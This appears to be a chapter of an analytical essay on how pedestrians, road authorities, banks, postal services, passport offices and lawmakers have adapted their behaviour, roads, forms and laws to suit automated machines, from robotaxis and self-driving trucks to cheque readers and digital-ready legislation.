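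Trust in driverless cars rose overall, most clearly among people who felt comfortable crossing in front of them. People who said they often made mistakes as pedestrians, or seldom gave way to vehicles, trusted the cars more than others. Chang and colleagues suggest that careless pedestrians had more chances to see the cars stop for them, while polite ones let the cars pass and learned less about them.

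This supports the first step in Millard-Ball's argument, that people learn from experience that the cars will stop, but it doesn't establish the next step, that they take advantage of it. The published results cover what participants said about trust, but not whether they waited less as the 20 minutes went on. The researchers had also asked them to cross as often as possible, which people don't normally do.

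Soni and Fox (2026), in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, tested a vehicle that does not always give way. Each of 27 participants crossed 20 times in front of a small self-driving vehicle. Whenever the person and the vehicle were on course to meet, the software chose between full speed and half speed every half second, partly at random. Slowing down became more likely as they got closer, but it was never certain. The aim was to avoid what roboticists call the freezing robot problem, in which a machine that gives way to everyone never gets anywhere.

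Pedestrians went first in 57 per cent of the contested situations. That figure is weak evidence of who would go first on a real street, because the experimenters moved the vehicle's starting point closer after a pedestrian won and further away after a pedestrian lost. This pushes the results towards an even split. The vehicle also moved at only 0.2 metres a second, less than half a mile an hour, and the participants had to take tiny steps to match it.

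The pedestrians behaved roughly as the game predicts, becoming more likely to give way as the vehicle approached. However, in the model that fit best, they treated a collision as no worse than losing three seconds. At that speed, they may have been avoiding an uncomfortable near-miss more than an injury.

A person sat in the vehicle with a switch that could cut the power, and used it for three emergency stops. The participants involved in these stops said they were deliberately testing the person with the switch, and would have been less aggressive without that protection. This is the experiment's closest match to Millard-Ball's prediction, since they acted more aggressively when they knew somebody would stop the vehicle. But three stops are very few, and Soni and Fox did not run the same test with a vehicle that always yields.

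People also vary in how much care they take. The University of Glasgow's *Self-driving cars may need to adapt to share roads safely with runners* describes an augmented-reality study in which runners took more risks at crossings than walkers did. Some ran in front of oncoming virtual cars to keep up their pace, and the cars "hit" several of them. The researchers warn that developers have mostly trained driverless cars to expect the more cautious behaviour of walkers. They want the results to help make the cars safer around runners, which puts the work of adapting on the manufacturer.

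There is still little evidence that large numbers of people exploit robotaxis on real streets. The opening scene in Changing Lanes, in which a man with an iced coffee strolls in front of a Waymo, is imaginary. Better evidence comes from Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, who told Bindley (2025), in *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*, that the company's cars had become disruptive when they were too passive. Waymo had therefore been making them "confidently assertive", which he called necessary for expanding in San Francisco. He was talking about busy traffic in general, so his remarks don't show how much of the trouble came from pedestrians.

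Here the company changed the software instead of asking for fences or fines, but pedestrians still noticed. One man told Bindley he was caught off guard when a Waymo began to accelerate as soon as he had passed in front of it in a crosswalk. A human driver might well have done the same, but people who had got used to the cars driving very cautiously now had to learn that they would start moving sooner.

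No American city appears to have changed its rules for pedestrians because of robotaxis, and the recent loosening of jaywalking laws had other causes. Cities have offered advice instead. When Waymo began service in San Antonio in March 2026, the city told cyclists in *Driverless Cars Have Come to San Antonio* (2026) to ride predictably and signal their turns, and reminded pedestrians that a marked crosswalk was the safest place to cross. It also told people never to approach or touch the cars, because doing so could confuse the system. Apart from that warning, much the same advice would apply to cars with human drivers.

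### Waymo's safety record

The largest body of evidence on driverless cars on roads shared with human drivers, cyclists and pedestrians comes from Waymo. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. They had been in seven crashes that injured a pedestrian. Waymo estimates that human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas would have been in about 93 such crashes.

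Waymo has to estimate the human crash rate for this comparison because nobody records human crashes the way driverless-car companies must record theirs. It starts with police-reported crashes on the kinds of road its cars use, excluding freeways. It adjusts the rate to reflect the parts of each city where its cars drive most, since some areas are more dangerous. It then raises the human figure to allow for the estimated 32 per cent of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. The count includes crashes regardless of fault.

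Waymo's staff did this analysis, and the last adjustment favours the company. Without it, the expected number of pedestrian crashes would fall only to about 63, and the seven recorded would still be 89 per cent fewer. Errors in the other adjustments would have to be very large to remove the difference. The data come from reports that companies must file with the federal government, and Waymo publishes enough detail for other researchers to check which crashes it counted.

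In January 2026, the transport writer David Zipper argued in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (2026) that the question remained open, and that even if the cars did prove safer, there were better ways to prevent fatal crashes. Six months later, researchers outside Waymo published their own comparison. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, covered about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. It counted only crashes that an ordinary driver would probably have reported to the police. Waymo's cars had 68 per cent fewer such crashes per mile than human drivers, and 81 per cent fewer crashes with injuries.

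The overall reduction was only 35 per cent in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was slightly higher than human drivers'. IIHS gives no separate figure for pedestrians, and its data end before the change in driving style that Ludwick described. Waymo's own total includes the years after that change but combines them with earlier ones, so it can't show whether assertive driving made crossing the road more dangerous.

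Pedestrians in these five areas received no training before the cars arrived, beyond the kind of advice San Antonio later published. Waymo has therefore come close to what Brooks said the industry had promised, and its cars did not need the extra help that Ng asked for. The same may not be true of other companies. IIHS could not calculate their crash rates because they do not publish how many miles their cars drive without a human driver.

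Still, Waymo's cars benefit from the caution that pedestrians learned around human drivers a century ago. The crash figures can't show how well the cars would manage among crowds like those of 1910, or how much longer trips would take.

### What driverless cars ask of other people

Fire crews and police have had to adapt more than pedestrians have. In 2023, San Francisco's fire department complained that driverless cars had got in the way of its crews dozens of times, and its officers had to work out how to move a car with nobody in it. City officials also wanted more information about the cars' performance and, according to Fortune (2023), criticised Waymo and Cruise, a rival owned by General Motors, for trying to keep basic operating data confidential.

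Waymo responded partly by training emergency workers and publishing instructions on how to contact its staff and handle its cars. Public employees have to make time for this training and change what they do. This may be worthwhile, since fire crews also have to learn where to cut the power in an electric car. But firefighters can usually get a human driver to move a car by shouting, which takes no special training.

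Police face a similar difficulty with traffic offences. One night in September 2025, two officers in San Bruno, California, saw a Waymo make an illegal U-turn and pulled it over. One of the officers told Bindley that a window rolled down and a Waymo employee apologised through a speaker. State law at the time did not let them ticket a car without a driver. Since July 2026, California police have been able to send the company a violation notice instead. The state has also required companies to direct their cars away from an area when emergency officials tell them to, which moves some of the work back to the operator.

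In Texas, cities have less power to make such demands. Officials in Austin said in 2023 that the state legislature had taken away their power to regulate driverless cars, Fortune reported. Austin's schools later reported 19 violations in which Waymo's cars drove past stopped school buses with their red lights flashing and stop signs extended, according to MotorBiscuit, a motoring website. The federal road-safety agency opened an investigation. In 2018, Ng had used school buses as an example of how people learn to drive carefully around a new kind of vehicle. In Austin, the driverless cars were breaking a rule that human drivers were expected to know.

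The school district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the roads while children were getting on and off buses, which would have left passengers without the service at those times. Waymo declined and changed the software instead. If the new software works, this is the better solution, because the cars can run all day and no child has to do anything differently. Until it works, however, children bear the risk of any mistake, and a temporary limit on the service would have protected them.

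Open doors are a smaller problem. If a passenger gets out of a Waymo and leaves a door open, the car can't drive away until somebody closes it. In early 2026, Waymo was paying delivery workers in Atlanta to close the doors of stranded cars. Waymo didn't have to change its driving software or service area. The workers had agreed to help and were paid for it, unlike a firefighter who has to deal with a car blocking the road. A motor that closes the door would make their help unnecessary.

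Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025 but withdrew its cars from freeways in 2026 because of problems in construction zones. Road crews move cones and lanes from night to night, which can close a route that was open the day before. The withdrawal let road crews carry on as before, but Waymo's passengers had to take slower routes. Waymo could instead have pressed highway agencies to mark every site in a way that suited its cars.

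## Do driverless vehicles need their own lanes?

Waymo took its cars off freeways when roadworks gave them trouble. Japan's government has tried changing the road instead. On weeknights from March 2025, it gave self-driving trucks priority in one lane along about 100 kilometres of the Shin-Tomei Expressway, south-west of Tokyo. It also installed roadside equipment to send the trucks information about roadworks and about traffic their sensors couldn't detect. The trucks still had drivers aboard.

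The American company Aurora has run driverless trucks on ordinary highways in Texas, so such trucks can manage without their own lane on at least some roads. A lane might still make them safer, or let them start work sooner on roads that are too hard for them now. Japan's trial gives some evidence on both possibilities.

### What a lane takes away

A truck in a fenced lane reserved for driverless trucks would have little to do except steer and keep its distance from the truck ahead. Nobody would cut in front of it, slow down unexpectedly or step into the road. An expressway already provides some of this protection by keeping out pedestrians and cyclists and separating the two directions of traffic, but it still has other drivers who travel at different speeds and change lanes.

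Jen, writing in the magazine *Civil Engineering* in 2024, describes an earlier test on the Shin-Tomei. In 2021, a line of automated trucks followed a truck with a human driver for 15 kilometres. Other cars could slip in between the trucks, and the whole line had to move over where the road lost a lane. A reserved lane would prevent both problems if other drivers kept out of it.

A dedicated lane would not help a driverless truck get onto the expressway. Cars can accelerate 1.3 to 2 times as hard as a heavy truck when they merge, and a truck 12 metres long needs a bigger gap. At the start of the merging section, the truck's own sensors can't yet detect the vehicles it will have to fit between. Japan's transport ministry (MLIT) describes its solution in *自動運転車とのインフラ連携の取組について*, a set of slides on roadside support for automated vehicles. Sensors beside the main carriageway measure the position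 and speed of approaching traffic, and a radio transmitter on the slip road sends this information to the truck. The truck then times its acceleration to arrive next to a gap. Electronic signs tell drivers on the main road that an automated truck is about to join.

The transmitter sends an update every tenth of a second, according to Nakagawa, Yamamoto and colleagues in *自動運転トラック向け路車協調システムの開発*, a paper from the government institute that developed the system. The institute originally designed the system for cars and had to change it for trucks, because a truck on a short slip road can't speed up enough to choose a gap in the traffic and has to hold back instead.

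A second service warns trucks of roadworks, broken-down vehicles and fallen objects further ahead. Trucks need a long distance to change lanes, so an early warning helps them more than it helps cars.

### The Shin-Tomei trial

The trucks had priority in the left-hand lane from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m., but other vehicles could still use it, and many did. MLIT compared traffic in October 2024, before the priority lane existed, with traffic in October 2025. Between 10 and 11 p.m., the share of heavy vehicles using the left-hand lane rose from 43 to 45 per cent. The share did not fall in any hour of the night.

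The ministry concluded that the lane had made no marked difference to traffic, partly because there were so few automated trucks. People who rode in them wanted other drivers to know more about the lane. In one case, an automated truck travelling at 80 kilometres an hour caught up with a vehicle doing less than 70, which stayed in front of it for more than a minute. Because these trucks never had an empty lane, the trial provides very little evidence of how one would affect a self-driving truck.

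It is more informative about the roadside equipment. Of 74 merges with the equipment switched on, 64 per cent would have gone smoothly without any help. In another 27 per cent, or 20 merges, the truck used its information to adjust its timing and joined smoothly. In the remaining 9 per cent the gap was still too small and, according to the ministry, the driver stepped in.

The ministry also counted how often a vehicle behind the truck changed lanes to avoid it. This happened in 8.3 per cent of 48 merges without the system, and in none of the 20 that succeeded because of the system. The comparison is biased in the system's favour because it leaves out the merges that went badly. Even without that bias, if the true rate with the system were also 8.3 per cent, there would be about an 18 per cent chance of seeing none in 20. In a different sample, Nakagawa and colleagues report avoidance in 4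 per cent of supported merges, well below the rate without support. The system probably helps, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

The early warnings worked when they identified the lane with the problem. The system could give the lane for roadworks, but only the position along the road for breakdowns and debris. The trucks never received warnings about some events.

Trucks also made complete hands-off trips, leaving one service area, joining the expressway, and parking at another. MLIT found no major fault in the automated driving, but drivers had to take over when parked vehicles blocked the acceleration lane or stuck out into the connecting road, and when another driver tailgated a truck that was keeping to the speed limit inside a service area. A reserved lane on the main carriageway wouldn't have prevented any of these problems.

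In February 2026, the software company TIER IV, the parcel carrier Yamato Transport and the truck maker Mitsubishi Fuso carried customers' freight between Tokyo and Osaka in a semi-trailer truck. Logistics Manager reports two round trips on a route of about 500 kilometres, with automated driving for around 100 kilometres on the Shin-Tomei expressway. The truck had Level 2+ automation, which steers and controls speed under human supervision, and EVMagz notes that a driver stayed in the cab to intervene if necessary. TIER IV told Transport Journal (2026) that the truck kept to its schedule as reliably as a manually driven one. Two round trips are enough to show that the technology fits into a carrier's timetable, but too few to show how often it would fail without a driver.

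### Where the human driver gets out

The Japanese company T2 wants its trucks to drive themselves only on the expressway part of the trip. Its chief executive explained the plan to a government panel in March 2026, according to the minutes in the Digital Agency's *Mobility Working Group (15th)* (2026). A driver collects the freight, takes the truck to a switching station near the expressway and gets out. The truck then drives itself to another station near its destination, where a second driver gets in and makes the delivery. T2 plans to start between the Tokyo and Osaka regions in the fiscal year that begins in April 2027, and hopes to have about 2,000 trucks by 2032. At the time of the meeting, its test drivers still sometimes had to take over in roadworks.

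The stations mean the truck doesn't have to drive on the hardest streets, but somebody has to find the land and build them. Nemoto, a logistics specialist at Keiai University who also addressed the panel, doubted that each freight company could afford its own. He proposed shared terminals, and thought that in about ten years Japan would need one on the scale of Tokyo's Shinjuku bus terminal, which handles more than 1,500 buses a day. He also expected that trucks would eventually be able to drive on ordinary roads and would no longer need the stations.

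Property companies are already building warehouses with direct access to expressway junctions. A truck could drive between two of these warehouses without using an ordinary street, so T2 would need no switching station.

### A shorter lane on a harder road

The ministry treats the Shin-Tomei trial as finished and has not lengthened the lane there. It is moving to about 40 kilometres of the Tohoku Expressway, north of Tokyo, again with a night-time priority lane. The merging lanes there are about 200 metres long, against about 500 on the Shin-Tomei, so trucks will have less room to correct a mistake. According to MLIT's *東北自動車道における自動運転トラック等の路車協調実証実験 実験車両協力者 公募要領*, the terms for companies that want to take part, the trial will also include trailers and passenger cars and should last until March 2028. Public bodies will provide the lane and the transmitters, while the companies will pay for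 their vehicles, staff and fuel and share their driving data free of charge.

This is far less than Japan once intended. Jen reported a plan for similar systems in 100 places by 2027. The ministry still thinks the equipment is useful enough to write technical standards for it. However, it bases that view on help with merging and early warnings, since it found no clear effect from the lane.

### A separate road for cargo

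The ministry has a more radical plan called the Autoflow Road. Unmanned carts would carry pallets between Tokyo and Osaka day and night. Their track could run along the central reservation or the shoulder of an expressway, or underneath it, according to ARC WATCHING's *自動物流道路の社会実装への道筋* (2025). The track would be closed to all other vehicles, which makes it much closer to Floridi's envelope than a priority lane is.

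MLIT's *The Vision of Autoflow Road Final Summary (Overview)* estimates that Japan will be short of 900 million tonnes of transport capacity by fiscal 2030, because the population is shrinking and the law now limits truck drivers' overtime. The ministry expects the Autoflow Road to cover only about 8 to 22 per cent of the shortfall, or roughly 70 to 200 million tonnes. It expects the first short sections to open by the mid-2030s, which is too late to help in 2030.

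The carts would have to travel at 70 to 80 kilometres an hour and carry standard pallets loaded no higher than 2.2 metres. Shippers would therefore have to adapt their packaging, and warehouses their loading equipment. MLIT's *令和７年度実証実験の結果について* reports that in the first trials, machines successfully moved pallets from trucks to carts and the carts drove themselves. However, the trials used single carts travelling straight, without merging, and the equipment was still too slow. The ministry hopes private investors will pay. It warns that a track at ground level would be difficult to build and that tunnels would be expensive.

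### Trucks that share the road

Aurora began driverless freight runs between Dallas and Houston in spring 2025, with no reserved lane and no roadside sensors. By that October, it had reported more than 100,000 driverless miles. That is too few miles to show much about fatal crashes, because trucks with drivers also have few of them per mile. Within weeks of the launch, Aurora put an observer back in the cab at the truck manufacturer's request, although the observer wasn't there to drive.

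Aurora has changed how the freight business works around its trucks, but not the highway. Nemoto told Digital Agency's panel that a freight company brings its trailer to an Aurora terminal with an ordinary tractor unit. Aurora attaches a driverless tractor for the long stretch, and the freight company collects the trailer at the other end. Aurora needs this exchange because it owns the tractors and can't run them where it has no detailed three-dimensional map. It plans to let freight companies own the tractors later. In October 2026, *USDOT maps the road ahead for autonomous trucks* (Garner-Bunch, 2026) still described American deployments as limited and reported federal plans to broaden them.

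Elsewhere, governments have put equipment beside roads without reserving a lane for trucks. In 2024 Michigan opened a three-mile pilot on Interstate 94 between Detroit and Ann Arbor, with sensors that track ordinary traffic. It is the first part of a planned 39-mile corridor. The same year, China's government chose 20 cities to try its "vehicle-road-cloud" programme, which links vehicles and roadside sensors to shared computers. Beijing planned to spend about 9.9 billion yuan ($1.4 billion) on a system covering about 6,000 junctions. That averages more than 1.6 million yuan a junction, including the central computers.

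China is also developing automated trucks that rely mainly on their own sensors. Nemoto told the panel that the Chinese company Pony.ai uses cheap sensors without detailed maps and is preparing to run driverless trucks behind a lead truck with a person aboard. An official at an institute under the transport ministry expects large-scale automated freight on fixed trunk routes by 2030, according to 钛媒体's *交通运输部公路科学研究院徐剑：加快推动自动驾驶干线大通道走廊试点示范* (2026).

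Self-driving trucks have progressed further in Texas, without a dedicated lane, than in Japan, which has one. But Texas also has different roads, laws and traffic, and its trucks come from Aurora, which has much more money than Japan's T2. T2 had raised 11.5 billion yen by March 2026, while its chief executive said that foreign competitors had spent hundreds of billions. T2 might be behind Aurora on any road. A fair test would be to run the same trucks along the same expressway on alternate nights, with and without the lane, and count how often the driver had to take over. Japan made roughly this kind of comparison for merging, but not for the lane.

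### What other drivers and taxpayers get

The argument for lanes is strongest where drivers are scarce and trucks can nearly drive themselves. If a truck can handle everything on an expressway except short slip roads, help with merging could bring it into service years earlier than waiting for better software. Matsubara, Yamamoto and Nakagawa justified the Japanese research in *道路インフラからの支援による自動運転トラックの実現に向けた取組* (2025) on the grounds that vehicles alone could not yet replace human drivers on real roads. So far the equipment hasn't brought that earlier start. Japan's truck makers were aiming for fiscal 2026, according to Just Auto, and T2 now plans for 2027.

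Other traffic could benefit too. A warning about a fallen load two kilometres ahead would help human drivers, and the ministry wants passenger cars to use the same information. If trucks merge more smoothly, fewer drivers have to swerve around them.

A priority lane takes little from other drivers, because they can keep using it. An exclusive lane would have forced them out. According to the ministry's figures, about 350 heavy vehicles an hour were using the left-hand lane between 10 and 11 p.m. in October 2025, and all of them would have had to move into the other lanes to make way for a handful of test trucks. An exclusive lane might be reasonable with thousands of automated trucks, but by then the trucks might not need it.

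Nemoto pointed out that American and Chinese trucks merge without roadside support, though he did not deny that it was useful. He wanted the government to show that the benefits justified a considerable investment, and to decide how much of it the trucks' operators should pay.

The equipment also needs maintenance. In Shimotsuke, a roadside camera meant to help automated buses sank a few millimetres on its mounting and no longer covered the right area. In Shijonawate, faulty software signalled to a bus that a junction was clear when the bus should have stopped. The staff on board intervened, and the repair took about 19 days. Without staff, the bus would have needed some other way to detect that the signal was wrong.

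Radio standards can change too. The Tohoku trial will use transmitters in the 5.8 gigahertz band, while Japan's communications ministry is clearing the 5.9 gigahertz band for vehicles. Developers of newer driving systems, which learn from human driving and rely on cameras, told the transport ministry that roads that are easy for people are also easy for their AI. If they are right, clear signs at roadworks will stay useful longer than transmitters whose signals only certain trucks can receive.

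Sensors helped buses in trials in five Japanese cities. When buses turned right across oncoming traffic, staff had to intervene in 14.5 per cent of 435 trips without roadside information and 3.9 per cent of 558 trips with it. But the city of Kashiwa got a similar kind of improvement largely by changing road markings. It moved a stop line back six metres and removed some hatched markings, and interventions at the junction fell from 0.22 to 0.06 per trip, though new markings elsewhere on the route account for part of that drop. Bus and taxi drivers were also asked about the stop line, since moving it gives them more room when a large vehicle turns towards them.

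## How did forms, addresses and laws come to be written for machines?

American banks were changing cheques to suit machines decades before Japan adapted an expressway for trucks. In the early 1950s, people could write a cheque on paper of almost any size and colour, according to Thelen's *ERMA*, a history of an early banking computer. When a cheque reached Bank of America, staff had to work out from the signature which branch held the account.

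### Cheques

Bank of America was then the largest bank in the world and was gaining 23,000 cheque accounts a month. An experienced bookkeeper could update about 2,000 accounts in a working day. If every account needed updating daily, the bank would need another eleven or twelve bookkeepers each month. Banks were closing by two in the afternoon to get the work done. In 1950, Bank of America asked the Stanford Research Institute, now called SRI, whether a machine could take over the bookkeeping.

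SRI's *Banking automation* recounts that the engineers immediately asked for changes to the cheques. Nothing on a blank cheque identified the customer, and the bank kept its accounts in alphabetical order, so adding an account meant rearranging the list. At SRI's urging, the bank gave each account a number and printed it on the cheques. It could then add new accounts at the end of the list without moving the others. This would probably have helped the clerks even without the machine.

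The machine, called ERMA, still had to read the number. The engineers first tried reading printed characters with light. According to SRI's *ERMA and MICR, the Origin of Electronic Banking*, this worked in the laboratory but failed on cheques that banks had covered with stamps and endorsements. They switched to an ink containing magnetisable particles. A magnetic sensor does not detect ordinary ink, so it could read a number hidden by a stamp.

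The digits have odd shapes because of how this sensor works. As the cheque moves past, the sensor measures how much magnetic ink lies in a narrow vertical strip, but not where in the strip the ink is. The design site 99% Invisible explains that the machine therefore receives each number as a wave that rises and falls.

Ordinary digits can produce identical waves. On a digital clock, a 2 and a 5 each have three horizontal bars and one short vertical bar on either side. The vertical bars are at different heights, but every strip contains the same amount of ink, so the sensor couldn't tell them apart. The designers of the magnetic font gave each digit its own wave by putting thick and thin parts at different distances across it. They also kept the digits legible, because a person had to take over when the machine failed.

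The designers of the font used on American cheques had to revise it once. Devroye's *Type Design Information Page* describes a trial with about 50 printers and five machine companies, and notes that machines sometimes mistook the symbol marking the bank's number for an 8. The designers changed the symbol, and the revised font, E-13B, is still in use.

Bank employees had more trouble adapting than the font's designers did. Thelen recalls that they couldn't see why plain black ink wouldn't do, since they could read it perfectly well. Some of their rubber stamps used magnetic ink, which had never mattered before, but now a stamp in the wrong place made the number unreadable to the machine. Customers went on writing the amount by hand, and the bank then printed it in magnetic ink so that other machines could read it.

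By 1966, ERMA was handling more than 750 million cheques a year. The Federal Reserve, which passes cheques between banks, then put pressure on people still using the old kind by refusing, from September 1967, to treat an item as a cheque unless it carried the bank's number in magnetic ink. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis (1967) warned customers that cheques without the number would face delays and perhaps a charge. Its fast machines could process 60,000 items an hour, forty times as many as the equipment for cheques that didn't conform. By April 1967, only about 2 per cent of items nationwide lacked the number, though the figure was 6.4 per cent in the St. Louis district.

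The change ended some useful habits. Shops used to keep blank cheques for forgetful customers, who filled in the name of their own bank. Other people crossed out the bank's name printed on a cheque and wrote in another. A clerk would have understood the correction, but the machine read the magnetic number of the crossed-out bank and sent the cheque there.

### Addresses

The US Post Office couldn't refuse letters so easily. When it introduced the ZIP code in July 1963, it was already developing machines to read the five digits. The first digit stands for one of ten large areas of the country, and the rest narrow this down to a local post office. The Library of Congress's *Zip-a-Dee-Doo-Dah* (2013) explains that the machines would be practical only once most senders used the code. The first machines had to recognise digits in common printed typefaces and process about 36,000 addresses an hour.

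The Post Office began its push for ZIP codes with government agencies and businesses that sent mail in bulk. It promoted them to everyone else with a cartoon postman called Mr. ZIP, a jingle sung by Ethel Merman and a ZIP code for Santa Claus. Some people resisted because they worried about "being turned into numbers", a postal historian told TIME's *The ZIP Code Turns 50*. At first, letters without a code took about as long as before, but the Post Office later gave priority to mail that had one. By the end of the 1960s, most people were used to ZIP codes.

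The Postal Service, formerly the Post Office, also prefers addresses laid out in a particular way. USPS's *A1 Readability* recommends capital letters in dark ink, with no punctuation except certain hyphens, inside an invisible rectangle that begins five-eighths of an inch from the bottom of the envelope. A company can set up its printer once to do this, but people writing birthday cards mostly don't follow the recommendations. *Postal Service tests handwriting recognition system* (Saldarini, 1999) quotes a software supplier who said the main difficulty was people writing all over the envelope, not sloppy handwriting.

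The Postal Service hired people to read the addresses its machines couldn't. From 1994, sorting plants sent pictures of these addresses to remote encoding centres, where employees typed them in. NALC, the letter carriers' union, says the centres once employed about 32,000 typists. Managers planned the centres as a temporary fix and meanwhile paid researchers at the University at Buffalo and several companies to improve the software.

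| | Encoding centres | Images typed in a year | Addresses machines could read |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1997** | 55 | 19 billion | About 2 per cent of handwritten ones |
| **2013** | 2 | 2.4 billion | Nearly 98 per cent of handwritten ones |
| **2024** | 1 | About 840 million | About 99 per cent of all addresses |

The first two rows come mainly from USPS's *Technology Enhancements Prompt Postal Service To Close Wichita Remote Encoding Center* (2013). The 2 per cent figure is from a contractor's announcement reproduced in University at Buffalo's *Pioneers in AI Systems*. The same announcement put the figure at 53 per cent by June 1999. The last row is based on USPS's *The Postal Service's digital detectives are marking a milestone* (2024), which reports 2.3 million images a day and more than 730 employees at the remaining centre in Salt Lake City.

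Better software explains most of the early decline. It probably explains less of the fall since 2013, because machines could already read nearly everything by then. Americans have also been sending fewer handwritten letters, which leaves fewer handwritten addresses to read. The change is slightly smaller than the number of centres suggests, because Salt Lake City took over difficult work from the centres that closed.

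The Postal Service eventually improved its machines until they could handle ordinary envelopes, but it kept the ZIP code. The code helps the software, which finds the block of writing that looks like an address and then searches for a town and state, a ZIP code and a street. If the writer includes both the town and the code, the software has two chances to find the right place. By 1967, other organisations were also using the code. Kentucky's health department traced the spread of diseases by patients' ZIP codes, and insurers used the codes to assign claims investigators.

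### Passport photographs

In September 2005, Britain began requiring a neutral expression in passport photographs. According to the Mail & Guardian's *Keep a straight face, Britons told* (2005), this was because facial-recognition systems compare facial features and work best when the mouth is closed. A Home Office spokesperson added that someone smiling or frowning wasn't giving a true representation of their face.

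The rule follows international standards. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, sets the specifications for machine-readable passports. Under its *Illustrative Guidelines for Portraits in an MRP*, the person should face the camera squarely, with "a neutral expression and the mouth closed", and the head should fill a specified share of the picture. *DFIC* (2026), a paper about a collection of test photographs, lists three key documents: ICAO's Doc 9303, its technical report on portrait quality, and a standard called ISO/IEC 19794-5.

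A strict standard can also cause trouble for the offices that issue passports. An ICAO working paper proposed adjusting ISO/IEC 19794-5 to keep applications moving smoothly without making facial recognition worse.

It isn't clear how much today's software needs people to keep a straight face. Gentric (2021), in a presentation for the face-recognition company IDEMIA, said that expression doesn't affect performance much, and noted that the standards became increasingly precise about open mouths and visible teeth between 2005 and 2019. IDEMIA sells these systems, so it has a reason to present them as robust, though a company with that interest could equally have blamed its errors on people smiling. A related standard, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric sample quality — Part 5* (2025), still includes "mouth closed" among the things that software should measure.

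The neutral expression that helps machines may make faces harder for human inspectors to identify. Psychologists at the University of York asked volunteers to decide whether pairs of photographs showed the same stranger, and found that a toothy smile made people easier to identify. The volunteers weren't border officers, who are trained and usually have the person in front of them, so the result may not hold at a border.

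Some applicants keep a straight face, as the rules require, and still have to explain their photographs because the software misreads them. In 2019, Joshua Bada, a Black man from London, uploaded a photograph to the Home Office's online checker, which mistook his lips for an open mouth. He overrode the result with the explanation "My mouth is closed, I just have big lips", as Bailiwick Express reported. The Home Office had launched the checker knowing that it struggled with very light and very dark skin.

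### Two ways to read handwriting

Apple and Palm took opposite approaches to making handheld computers read handwriting. Apple's Newton, launched in 1993, was designed to read its owner's normal handwriting. It compared what the person wrote with the words in its dictionary, so it could turn an untidy word into a completely different one. Newspaper cartoonists made fun of it. Palm's Pilot, launched in 1996, had users write in an alphabet called Graffiti, in which nearly every letter was a single simplified stroke, such as an A without a crossbar.

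The simplification meant that the software no longer had to handle each person's own way of forming letters, and that lifting the pen marked the end of a letter. Users wrote one letter at a time in a small area, so the software never had to work out where one letter ended and the next began.

People learned Graffiti quickly. MacKenzie and Zhang (1997), in *The Immediate Usability of Graffiti*, calculated that 79 per cent of the strokes matched ordinary Roman letters. They then had 25 people enter the alphabet five times. After one minute with a reference chart, the participants got 86 per cent of the letters right, and after five minutes of practice they got 97 per cent. A week later, with no further practice, they still got 97 per cent.

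That is good for a first attempt but would be annoying in daily use, because with 3 per cent of letters wrong, about one in seven five-letter words would contain a mistake. Regular users presumably did better. The test involved writing out the alphabet, which is easier than composing a note while standing. It also didn't include the Newton, so it doesn't show how much more accurate Graffiti was by comparison.

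Palm sold more than a million Pilots in about a year and a half, while Apple sold far fewer Newtons and gave up on them in 1998. These sales alone don't show that asking people to adapt was the better strategy, because the Pilot was also smaller, cost less than half as much as the first Newton, and copied its contents to a desktop computer at the press of a button. Apple had greatly improved the Newton's reading of printed letters by 1996, but the Newton's reputation was already poor. The best evidence that the Pilot's alphabet itself mattered is that Palm had sold Graffiti as an add-on for the Newton before it made a computer of its own. Some Newton owners bought Graffiti, which required them to learn a special alphabet, even though the Newton already came with software that read their handwriting.

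Palm customers who learned Graffiti benefited from it themselves, unlike the letter writer who looks up a ZIP code so that the Postal Service can save on sorting. But in 2003, after a patent dispute with Xerox, Palm replaced Graffiti with a second version that formed some letters differently, and customers had to relearn those letters.

### Laws that software can apply

Rewriting a law to suit a computer is more serious than changing the typeface of the number on a cheque, because the new wording can change who gets what, while the cheque is worth the same in any typeface.

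An expensive failure gave Denmark's government a reason to try writing laws for machines. In 2015, it shut down an automated system that could not reliably collect money owed to public bodies in a lawful way. Danish officials later explained part of the difficulty in slides for the European Commission's *Digital-ready legislation* (2020). Different kinds of debt had different time limits, fees, rights of appeal and rules on taking money from wages, and the records of individual debts were incomplete and inconsistent.

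In January 2018, Danish parties from across parliament agreed that new legislation should be "digital-ready". Since that July, ministries have had to assess bills against seven principles:

1. The rules should be simple and clear.
2. Authorities should be able to communicate with people digitally.
3. Software should be able to process cases, wholly or partly.
4. Different authorities should use the same concepts and share data.
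5. They should handle data safely.
6. They should use existing public systems, such as the national digital login.
7. The law should help to prevent fraud and mistakes.

The first and third principles change the content of a law the most. The Danish Agency for Digital Government's *Political agreement regarding digital-ready legislation* warns that a law with many exceptions, or much room for discretion, may be difficult to administer. It also requires authorities to offer an alternative to people who can't use digital services.

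Denmark's law on environmental zones, which keep polluting diesel vehicles out of cities, follows the third principle. The European Commission's *Case Collection* (2020) describes how the law lets authorities photograph number plates and look them up in the vehicle register. The check works because the law's conditions are facts that a register can hold, such as a vehicle's age or whether it has a particle filter. A law against "needlessly dirty" vehicles would have required somebody to inspect the exhaust. The ministry had considered spot checks by people instead, but expected them to cost more and let more drivers cheat.

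Few people would miss an official's judgement about a van's filter, but the danger is greater in welfare, tax or family law. Suppose a student-grant rule lets officials cancel a repayment in "special circumstances". To automate it, parliament might replace the phrase with a list: a long illness, a birth, the death of a parent. A student who left university to nurse a dying grandmother would have had a good case under the old rule but would have none under the new one. But a student with a sick note would know whether they qualified, and would get the same answer from every office.

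In *Danish Digital Design and the Gradual Erosion of Technology Neutral Administrative Law*, the legal scholar Gøtze (2024) accepts that digital-ready laws bring efficiency and equal treatment. But he worries about the balance between open rules, which leave room for discretion, and closed rules, which rely on objective criteria. He argues that the reform may be pushing Danish law towards a simpler structure and weakening legal protection in a way its supporters overlook.

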